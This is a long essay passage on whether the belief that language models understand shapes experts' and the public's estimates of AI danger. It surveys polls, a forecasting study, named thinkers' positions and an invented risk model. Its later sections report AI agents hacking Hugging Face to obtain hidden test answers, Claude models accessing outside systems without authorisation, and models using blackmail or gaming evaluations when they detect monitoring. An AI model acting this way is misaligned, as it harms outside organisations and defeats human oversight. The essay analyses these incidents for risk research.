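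On a separate question, 36 percent agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Michael and colleagues measured how strongly answers to different questions were correlated, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no tendency either way. They don't report the correlation between the answers on understanding and on catastrophe, but it isn't among the 20 strongest they list between questions from different parts of the survey. The weakest correlation on that list is 0.28, so any link between the two beliefs was fairly weak, whether positive or negative.

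Belief in understanding correlated more strongly (0.42) with the belief that recent work was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). People who held this second belief also tended to find a catastrophe more plausible. But two moderate correlations like these don't guarantee that people who believe in understanding also tend to find a catastrophe more plausible.

Michael and colleagues also looked for sets of answers that tended to vary together. Belief in understanding was prominent in a set favourable to building ever larger models. Fear of catastrophe was prominent in a more pessimistic set, along with the beliefs that most NLP research is scientifically dubious and that the field will not do the world good. The two sets accounted for only 12 and 5 percent of the variation in answers, so they don't divide researchers neatly into groups. But they suggest that the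 people who feared AI in 2022 were not simply those most impressed by it. Women, for example, were less likely than men to think a text-only model could understand language (37 percent against 58), but more likely than respondents as a whole to find a catastrophe plausible (46 percent against 36).

People's fears could depend on their beliefs about understanding even if a survey found no correlation between believing that models understand and fearing a catastrophe. Hinton could say yes to the catastrophe question because a system that understands might take control, and Marcus could say yes because somebody might connect an unreliable system to weapons. Suppose that 50 of 100 researchers think models understand and 18 of them fear a catastrophe for that reason, while 18 of the other 50 fear one because they think models do not understand. The correlation is zero, although all 36 worried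 researchers base their fear on whether they think models understand. A survey could detect this only by asking separately about loss of control and harm from error.

### After ChatGPT

*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 303 researchers in fields that included NLP, machine learning and neuroscience, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29 percent agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent. More respondents called ants intelligent than called chatbots intelligent, and fewer called amoebas intelligent.

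The researchers were more willing to attribute understanding to current systems. When Højer and colleagues asked them which features on a list current systems lacked, only 36 percent selected language understanding. Højer and colleagues interpret this as a change from the even split in 2022.

An unticked box is weak evidence that a respondent saw no gap, though. On the same list, 47 percent did not tick embodiment, defined as being situated in a physical environment, even though ChatGPT has no body. Some people probably ticked only the gaps they thought most important. The two surveys also had different respondents and questions. The earlier one was about what a text-only model could ever do, while the later one was about existing systems.

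Age may matter more than the overall figures suggest. About 56 percent of students and 48 percent of postdoctoral researchers called current systems intelligent, but only about 23 percent of senior researchers did. If the younger researchers keep their view, opinion in the field will shift toward it as senior researchers retire.

Højer and colleagues did not ask about danger, so their results can't show whether the 29 percent were more worried than the rest. Both surveys also came before the proofs and rogue agents of 2026. Writers still cite the 2022 split as current opinion, as Nissani (2025) does in *Large Language Models Understanding*, but it shows only what respondents thought at the time.

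### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind experts' estimates of danger. He emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, about two-thirds from academics and only about ten from AI safety researchers. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the five statements whose answers were most closely connected.

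| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37 percent | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43 percent | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35 percent | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
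| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51 percent | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77 percent | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the other two, and Field calls this view "AI as a controllable tool". The last two also went together, as part of a view of AI as an uncontrollable agent. Some people still held parts of both views. Since 43 percent thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77 percent thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

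None of the nine statements is about understanding. The division is over goals and control, so it is closer to Hinton's premise about goals than to his claim that models understand. One respondent wrote that current models have "a broad understanding" but no motivations or objectives of their own. Bengio would like to build such a system.

The statement most closely related to AI minds was that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare that people should care about. Fifty-seven percent agreed, and Field found that respondents' answers were only weakly related to their other beliefs. Welfare is not the same as understanding, but the result suggests that people can take the idea of an AI mind seriously without being more afraid of AI.

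Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about AI safety research. One concept the survey asked about was "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will seek similar means, such as self-preservation. Among experts familiar with it, 29 percent thought that future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they haven't encountered the arguments. That may be right, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about AI safety.

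### Sceptics and worriers look for cruxes

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a more thorough study that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 people who were sceptical about the risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", generalists chosen for their skill at prediction. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

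They argued mainly about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10 percent | 25 percent |
| The same, at the end | 0.12 percent | 20 percent |
| AI kills more than 60 percent of people within a five-year period before 2100 | 1 percent | 32 percent |
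| AI outperforms people in over 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90 percent | 88 percent |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30 percent | 40 percent |
| Year when AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups understood each other's arguments well but barely changed their forecasts. Six of the concerned participants lowered theirs, but three of those six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take the risk seriously.

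Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, usually questions that events would settle by 2030. For the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely each answer was and how high they would put the risk if it turned out to be correct. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk at 25 percent and thinks a question has a 20 percent chance of a yes. A yes would lower their risk estimate to 6.2 percent, and a no would raise it to 29.7 percent. Weighted by probability, these average to the original figure, since 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. The question is useful because the two answers lead to very different estimates.

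The crux that would most narrow the disagreement between the groups was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 percent. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities were weaker cruxes. Whether their own peers would change their minds was a highly informative crux for both groups.

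Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main sources of disagreement about risk: how soon AI will far surpass people in every relevant field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Whether models understand is not among them, which is some evidence against Hinton's idea that disagreement about risk depends on that question. But the project favoured questions that events could settle by 2030, and there is no agreed test for understanding. Views about understanding could also contribute to the disagreement about timing, because someone who thinks, as LeCun does, that language models don't understand the physical world will expect progress to take longer.

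The same method could test Hinton's idea directly. Imagine two people who agree that the risk is 40 percent if models understand and 1 percent if they don't. One is 90 percent sure that models understand and the other is 90 percent sure that they don't, so their overall estimates are 36.1 and 4.9 percent. If they learned the answer, their disagreement would disappear. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Forecasting Research Institute, Jhrosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the study, suggests that people who disagree a lot probably have no question that would settle their disagreement this way, or they would already disagree less. The imaginary pair are an exception because they agree about what each answer would mean for the risk, which Hinton and LeCun do not. LeCun expects machines that understand the world to be safe too, so convincing him that today's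 models understand it would probably not move him to Hinton's estimate.

### The public's metaphors

Few members of the public have a worked-out theory of machine understanding, so asking them for one may not reveal much. In *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng and colleagues instead study the metaphors people use for AI, because these can reveal attitudes people find hard to put into words. According to the paper, some people see AI as a powerful tool for work, others see it as an assistant or companion they can trust with personal and professional problems, and many others see it as a threat to their livelihoods.

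A companion that helps with personal problems presumably has to understand them, or at least seem to, so people who attribute understanding to AI in this way would tend to trust it rather than fear it. They could then see it as less dangerous and rely on it too much, which would make it more dangerous in practice. The threat in these metaphors is mainly job loss, which people can fear even from a machine that understands nothing, as weavers did from power looms. Metaphors are therefore indirect evidence of whether people believe AI understands, and a survey would still have to ask people why they chose them.

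### Which belief comes first

If a new survey did find that people who attribute understanding to models also rate AI as more dangerous, the correlation wouldn't show which belief led to the other. People might infer danger from understanding, as Hinton does. But those who already fear AI might be quicker to see a mind in it, and those who think the danger is hype might be slower to accept that it understands anything. Hofstadter was terrified of AI in 2014, years before he thought that language models understood anything, so believing that they understand can't have been the original cause of his fear.

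A third possibility is that something else produces both beliefs. A person who watches an agent finish a week's work in an hour might conclude that it understands the work and that it could be dangerous, without inferring either from the other. Friends and colleagues could also influence both beliefs, which would fit the importance of peers in the forecasting study. Michael and colleagues also warn that some answers to their survey may reflect which camp a person identifies with as well as what they believe.

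Researchers could learn more by asking people what they would think of the risk if they changed their minds about understanding, or by questioning the same people several times to see which belief changes first. An experiment would be better still, and Field's survey included one. He randomly gave each expert one of four passages to read and compared their beliefs about AI before and after. Three of the passages warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. The experts became slightly more concerned, but not by enough to show that the passages had an effect. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

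Field's experiment measured beliefs about danger, but it did not vary whether AI was said to understand. To test whether this affects estimates of danger, researchers could give everyone the same account of what an AI system can do and what it has access to. They would tell half the participants that it understands its work and the other half that it only predicts words, then ask separately about loss of control, misuse and harm from error. They would also have to ask what participants thought the system could do, because many would probably assume that a system that "understands" is more capable, whatever the description said.

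## Whether understanding is the right question: the cases compared

Hinton thinks the argument about risk depends mainly on whether models understand. Many who disagree with him also base their case on understanding, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. The table gives each person's sense of the word, the danger they have in mind, and the further premise they need to connect the two.

| Who | What "understanding" means | Do language models have it? | Danger mainly in view | Premise that links the two |
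|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Internal features that capture the meanings of words | Yes | Loss of control | Systems that understand more than people will seek control to achieve their goals. |
| Yann LeCun | A world model that predicts the physical results of actions | No | Loss of control | A system without such a model can't take over, and a system with one can obey guardrails. |
| Douglas Hofstadter, in 2023 | Ideas that track the world, with some degree of consciousness | To some extent | Extinction; humanity being surpassed | Machine minds will soon outgrow human ones, which is a loss even if nobody gets hurt. |
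| Emily Bender | Connecting words to what a speaker intends | No | Harm from error; damage to trust in text | Readers can't easily stop treating fluent text as if somebody meant it. |
| Gary Marcus | Knowledge that holds up in unfamiliar cases | Superficially at best | Harm from error; misuse | Companies will give unreliable systems access to things that matter. |
| Melanie Mitchell | Common sense, including a grasp of what people mean | Not in 2019 | Harm from error | A machine clever enough to threaten humanity would pick up decent values on the way. |
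| Rob Bensinger and Eliezer Yudkowsky | Accurate prediction of what people want | Increasingly | Loss of control | Knowing what people want gives a system no reason to want it too. |
| Yoshua Bengio | Accurate theories of cause and effect | A good deal | Loss of control; misuse | Understanding becomes dangerous when a person or the training process adds goals. |

### Restating the disputes without the word

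A good way to find out whether one of these disputes is real is to restate it without the word "understand". Hinton's claim is then that models have rich internal features for the meanings of words, and LeCun's is that models can't reliably predict what will happen when someone pulls a tablecloth. These claims could both be true, so the dispute is partly verbal.

They still disagree about whether a system that knows little about the physical world could take control, and whether engineers can give a system goals that stay safe. In April 2023, according to the New Statesman, LeCun called an AI takeover "very, very low-probability and preventable rather easily". His claim that it is preventable has little to do with what today's models understand.

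LeCun and Marcus disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both think language models have a poor grasp of the world. LeCun sees little to fear because he is thinking of a takeover, while Marcus sees a lot to fear from bad answers and careless companies. They do disagree about how much harm flawed systems will cause, partly because LeCun assumes proper safety standards and Marcus doubts companies will adopt them unless forced to.

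Bender's dispute with Hinton is harder to sort out. She and Koller used the Chinese Room to warn that a system can seem from outside to understand when nothing inside it does. Van Dijk and colleagues reply that if a fluent Chinese speaker replaced the man in the room, nobody outside would notice the difference. That may not settle what understanding is, but it matters a great deal for danger, because a message that persuades somebody to hand over a password does the same harm whoever or whatever wrote it. Bender and Hinton's disagreement matters for the risk only if it leads them to expect different messages. It does to some extent, because Bender's argument implies that training on more text won't remove certain mistakes, while Hinton expects models to become better than people at persuasion.

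Mitchell and Bensinger disagree about whether a machine could know what people meant without caring. The word "understand" only confuses this question, because in ordinary speech an "understanding" person both knows what people mean and cares.

Hofstadter's case is unusual because part of what he feared in 2023 was that machines would have minds at all. In the other cases, understanding is at most a cause or a sign of the danger.

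### An invented example

Depending on the linking premises, a belief that language models understand can either raise or lower an estimate of their danger. The following numbers are invented and show only how this can happen.

Let the danger from a model be

D = (C × G × F) + (R × W).

The first product, C × G × F, is the probability of loss of control. C is the probability that the model is capable of taking control, G is the probability that a model this capable has goals that conflict with people's, and F is the probability that controls then fail. The second product, R × W, is the probability of harm from error. R is the probability that someone relies on the model, and W is the probability that it is wrong when they do.

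Suppose that a model that understands is more capable, better at getting round controls and wrong less often, but that people rely on it more. The pessimistic and hopeful assumptions differ only in G. Understanding does nothing to improve the model's goals under the pessimistic assumptions, but usually brings good values under the hopeful ones, much as Mitchell expects.

| Invented figures | Understands (pessimistic) | Understands (hopeful) | Does not understand (both) |
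|---|---|---|---|
| C, capable of taking control | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| G, goals conflict | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| F, controls fail | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Loss of control | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| R, someone relies on it | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| W, it is wrong | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Harm from error | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| D, total | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

Someone who isn't sure whether the model understands should average the totals, weighted by how likely they think each possibility is. If they think there is a 0.2 chance that it understands, the pessimistic total is 0.2 × 0.19 + 0.8 × 0.11 = 0.126. If new evidence raises that chance to 0.8, the total rises to 0.174. On the hopeful assumptions, the same evidence lowers the total from 0.102 to 0.078. The evidence switches between raising and lowering the total when G for a model that understands is about 0.23.

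The sum is flawed because it gives a takeover no more weight than a mistake that someone relied on. If a takeover counts 100 times as much, a stronger belief that the model understands raises the estimated danger even on the hopeful assumptions. Understanding would make the model safer only if G were below about 0.035. This may be why people who think mainly about takeovers get little comfort from the idea that a model which understands people will probably mean well.

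Now suppose tests show what the model can do, and that C is 0.6 and F is 0.5 whether or not it understands. The total for a model that doesn't understand rises from 0.11 to 0.25, which is higher than the pessimistic total for one that does. Learning that the model understands would then be slightly good news, because it would make mistakes less likely without raising the chance of a takeover. In these figures, understanding is alarming only as evidence of capability, and direct tests of capability would make that evidence unnecessary.

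### The case for dropping the question

Cowen objects to Hinton that dangerous scenarios don't require AI to resemble human minds. Stuart Russell makes the point more sharply in a thought experiment that Rufin VanRullen quotes in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (2025). Someone analyses a computer program and finds that running it will destroy the human race, then learns that it will also produce a form of machine consciousness. Russell says this should not change their prediction. On his view, the threat comes from the program's competence, meaning what it will bring about.

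The example works because the person already knows what the program will do. Nobody can work out what a language model will do by reading its billions of weights, so people must rely on less direct evidence. An accurate world model or a reliable grasp of a subject could be useful evidence, though consciousness may not be.

Roger Grosse was also talking about consciousness when he called it irrelevant to whether AI threatens humanity. According to the New Statesman's summary of his view, AI systems can be "both clueless and highly capable", and their ability to influence and control people is what matters. The article mentions a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot that encouraged his anxiety about the environment. Nobody can be sure how much the chatbot contributed to his death, but it was far weaker than today's systems and did not need to understand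 him to influence him.

VanRullen treats intelligence and consciousness as separate scales. He borrows Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and by consciousness he means subjective experience. He imagines making an existing AI conscious without making it more intelligent. The result would be a conscious machine about as intelligent as a mouse, or perhaps a parrot if it started as a language model, and he can't see how that would lead to doomsday.

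Adding subjective experience to a system, and nothing else, does not change whether it is dangerous. This does not depend on the comparison to a mouse, which is an odd one for systems that now prove long-open conjectures.

VanRullen allows two exceptions. The first is that consciousness might make AI safer by allowing it to feel empathy, as the neuroscientist Michael Graziano has argued. VanRullen notes a possible reply, that conscious humans are responsible for most existential threats so far, including nuclear weapons. The second is that some advanced abilities might require consciousness. Companies competing to build more capable systems would then build conscious ones, and consciousness would accompany danger without directly causing it. Both exceptions have close parallels in the dispute about understanding. Mitchell expects common sense to come with decent values, and LeCun thinks that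 human-level abilities require a world model.

Whether understanding matters to the risk of extinction depends on what the word means. If understanding requires conscious experience, VanRullen's argument that consciousness is irrelevant to that risk applies directly, and whether models understand is a poor guide to the risk. But behavioural understanding is much closer to what he calls intelligence, which he considers a direct predictor of the risk, so his argument doesn't show that this kind of understanding is irrelevant.

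*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that even superhuman intelligence doesn't establish existential danger by itself. A model that only writes text has few direct ways to affect the world unless people or software act on its output. A much less intelligent system can matter a great deal if companies deploy it widely or give it a critical job. In June 2023 David Barber, who directs University College London's AI centre, told the New Statesman that people "don’t give these systems the agency they would need" to carry out a takeover. This reason for calm didn't depend on what models understood, but it has become much weaker since companies began selling agents.

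Some people fear AI because it might be unlike a human mind. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning. Five of the pessimistic chains, from four speakers, start from the premise that superintelligent AI need not be conscious, have a body or resemble human minds. The speakers infer that its goals and methods could lie beyond human imagination, so people wouldn't see the danger coming. Hinton often argues from the opposite premise, that models understand much as people do, and reaches a similar conclusion. Four speakers are too few to show how common this reasoning is, but their arguments show that people can be pessimistic about AI without accepting Hinton's premise.

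### How evaluators judge the risk

Formal assessments of the risk don't have to make claims about understanding. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its conclusion about misalignment with eight claims, none of which is about whether the models understand anything. Three are that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely to pervade a model's behaviour. Others concern whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

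METR reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities. They had much less confidence in the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

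The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, although METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that no conclusions changed. If anything, these terms would favor a kinder verdict.

A reassurance that depends on limited capability will no longer hold as models improve. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considered Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Within a year Anthropic had to make a new case for much more capable models. Once a model can cause catastrophic harm, evaluators will need to know what it would do in situations they haven't tested, including some that are too dangerous to test.

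### The case for keeping the question

Understanding might help with such predictions. Van Dijk and colleagues take this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. If a woman runs towards a bus stop, an observer who supposes she wants to catch the bus can predict that she will wave to the driver, even without knowing anything about her neurons or ever having seen her wave. Engineers landing a rover on Mars, however, do better with a physical model. Van Dijk and colleagues think people dealing with language models are often more like the observer at the bus stop, and can use a model's supposed knowledge or confusion to explain its errors and judge its reliability.

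The taxi models illustrate how knowing what a system understands could let us predict its behaviour. Someone who knew that only the model trained on random wandering contained an accurate map could have predicted, before testing any detours, that this model would handle them best.

This supports asking whether a model understands, when understanding means having a world model, but it doesn't support judging a model by how well it talks. Anyone who inferred understanding from the correct definitions in the potemkin experiments would often have wrongly predicted that the model could apply the concepts it defined.

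A map also shows only where the taxi could go. To predict where it will go, an observer needs to know the driver's destination. Knowing whether a model understands is therefore more useful for predicting its competence in a new situation than its conduct. It may help a little in predicting conduct, because a model that grasps the reason for a rule can apply the rule to cases the people who wrote it never imagined. Bengio's Scientist AI is an extreme example of understanding separated from goals, since it is supposed to understand everything without having any goals of its own.

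Nobody yet has a reliable way to predict how an AI system will behave. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there is no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game them. In its risk report, Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes, and that some kinds of misalignment may appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find than it expects.

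Recognising an evaluation is a kind of understanding that bears on danger. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls it situational awareness, meaning that a model can report facts about itself, recognise its circumstances and adjust what it does. None of this requires consciousness, so an unconscious system could still behave well when it detects monitoring and badly when it doesn't. Greater understanding of this kind would make a model's test results less trustworthy, unless its goals were already good.

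Researchers could test whether evaluators need to ask if a model understands. They could take models with similar scores on ordinary capability tests, measure how accurate their world models are, and then put them in new situations. The question would be worth keeping if these measurements predicted which models would fail or misbehave better than capability scores and evidence about goals alone; otherwise, evaluators could drop it.

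### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets, to get hidden answers to the test. Commentators drew very different lessons from it, so the event is a useful check on how much their views depend on whether language models understand.

LeCun thinks the agents did nothing surprising. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that they were "doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do" and reports his view that the sandboxes were leaky. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, took a similar view in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). He said the agent had not gone rogue, because it had done what somebody asked it to do, though by cheating. He also thought OpenAI had probably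 been slightly reckless.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, disagreed with part of this. He accepted that the agent need not have developed malicious goals of its own. But he told Stokel-Walker that it was "definitely rogue" in the sense that its behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended, and that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to finish the task. Hobbhahn's argument is stronger. An employee who breaks into a rival's office because their manager asked for better sales figures has not done exactly what the manager asked.

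Others saw a warning about where AI is heading. Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of Abundant Security, told Stokel-Walker that people would look back on the incident as a turning point in AI safety. He said companies had run such tests for years, but their models were now powerful enough for a failed test to damage real systems. The known damage was limited at that stage. Hugging Face said the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets.

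Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) wrote in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of the same name, that the events were much worse than OpenAI's first announcements had implied. They described groups of agents that debated, chose leaders and investigated their own mortality.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) try to reconcile the two sides. They say AI safety researchers mostly saw an alignment crisis, while security practitioners mostly saw a failure to take basic precautions. They agree with the practitioners that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. But they don't think controlling agents is a solved problem, and they expect it to need much more investment as agents improve. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They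 say they underestimated how uneven AI's abilities are, and so how quickly it could improve at something like hacking.

None of these readings depends on whether the agents understood what they were doing. A leaky sandbox lets an agent out whether or not it understands. Saxe's warning is about capability, and Hobbhahn compares what the agent did with what OpenAI intended. Yudkowsky and his co-authors use the most mental language, such as "investigated their mortality". But if their description of the behaviour is accurate, agents that organised themselves to get around restrictions would be just as worrying even if that phrase meant only that they checked which processes had stopped. According to Cotra, the summer's incidents and the speed of AI progress persuaded a number of researchers and industry leaders that development should slow down soon. This fits the forecasting study, in which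 the strongest crux was also about what AI systems could do.

Understanding does matter for deciding what to fix. If the agents failed to grasp that another company's systems were off limits, clearer instructions or better common sense might have stopped them. If they knew this and broke in anyway, the fault lay in their goals, as it did when models called blackmail unethical and then used it. The damage to Hugging Face would be the same, but a developer who chose the wrong explanation might spend months on a remedy that didn't work.

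Similar incidents at Anthropic show how hard it can be to separate the two explanations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

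A model that believed those instructions would have thought it was attacking a harmless imitation. The incidents would then be partly harm from error, although the invented example above treats error and loss of control as separate. But the false instructions don't fully explain what happened. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the company's incidents, including the UK AI Security Institute's case, to poor operational security and two problems with the models: a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, and motivated reasoning, in which a model's aims influence what it concludes. A model with a task to finish might, for example, decide that a live system was probably part of the simulation because that would allow it to carry on. It would then misunderstand its situation because of its goals. Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily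 prevent this, since clever people are often very good at finding reasons to do what they already want.
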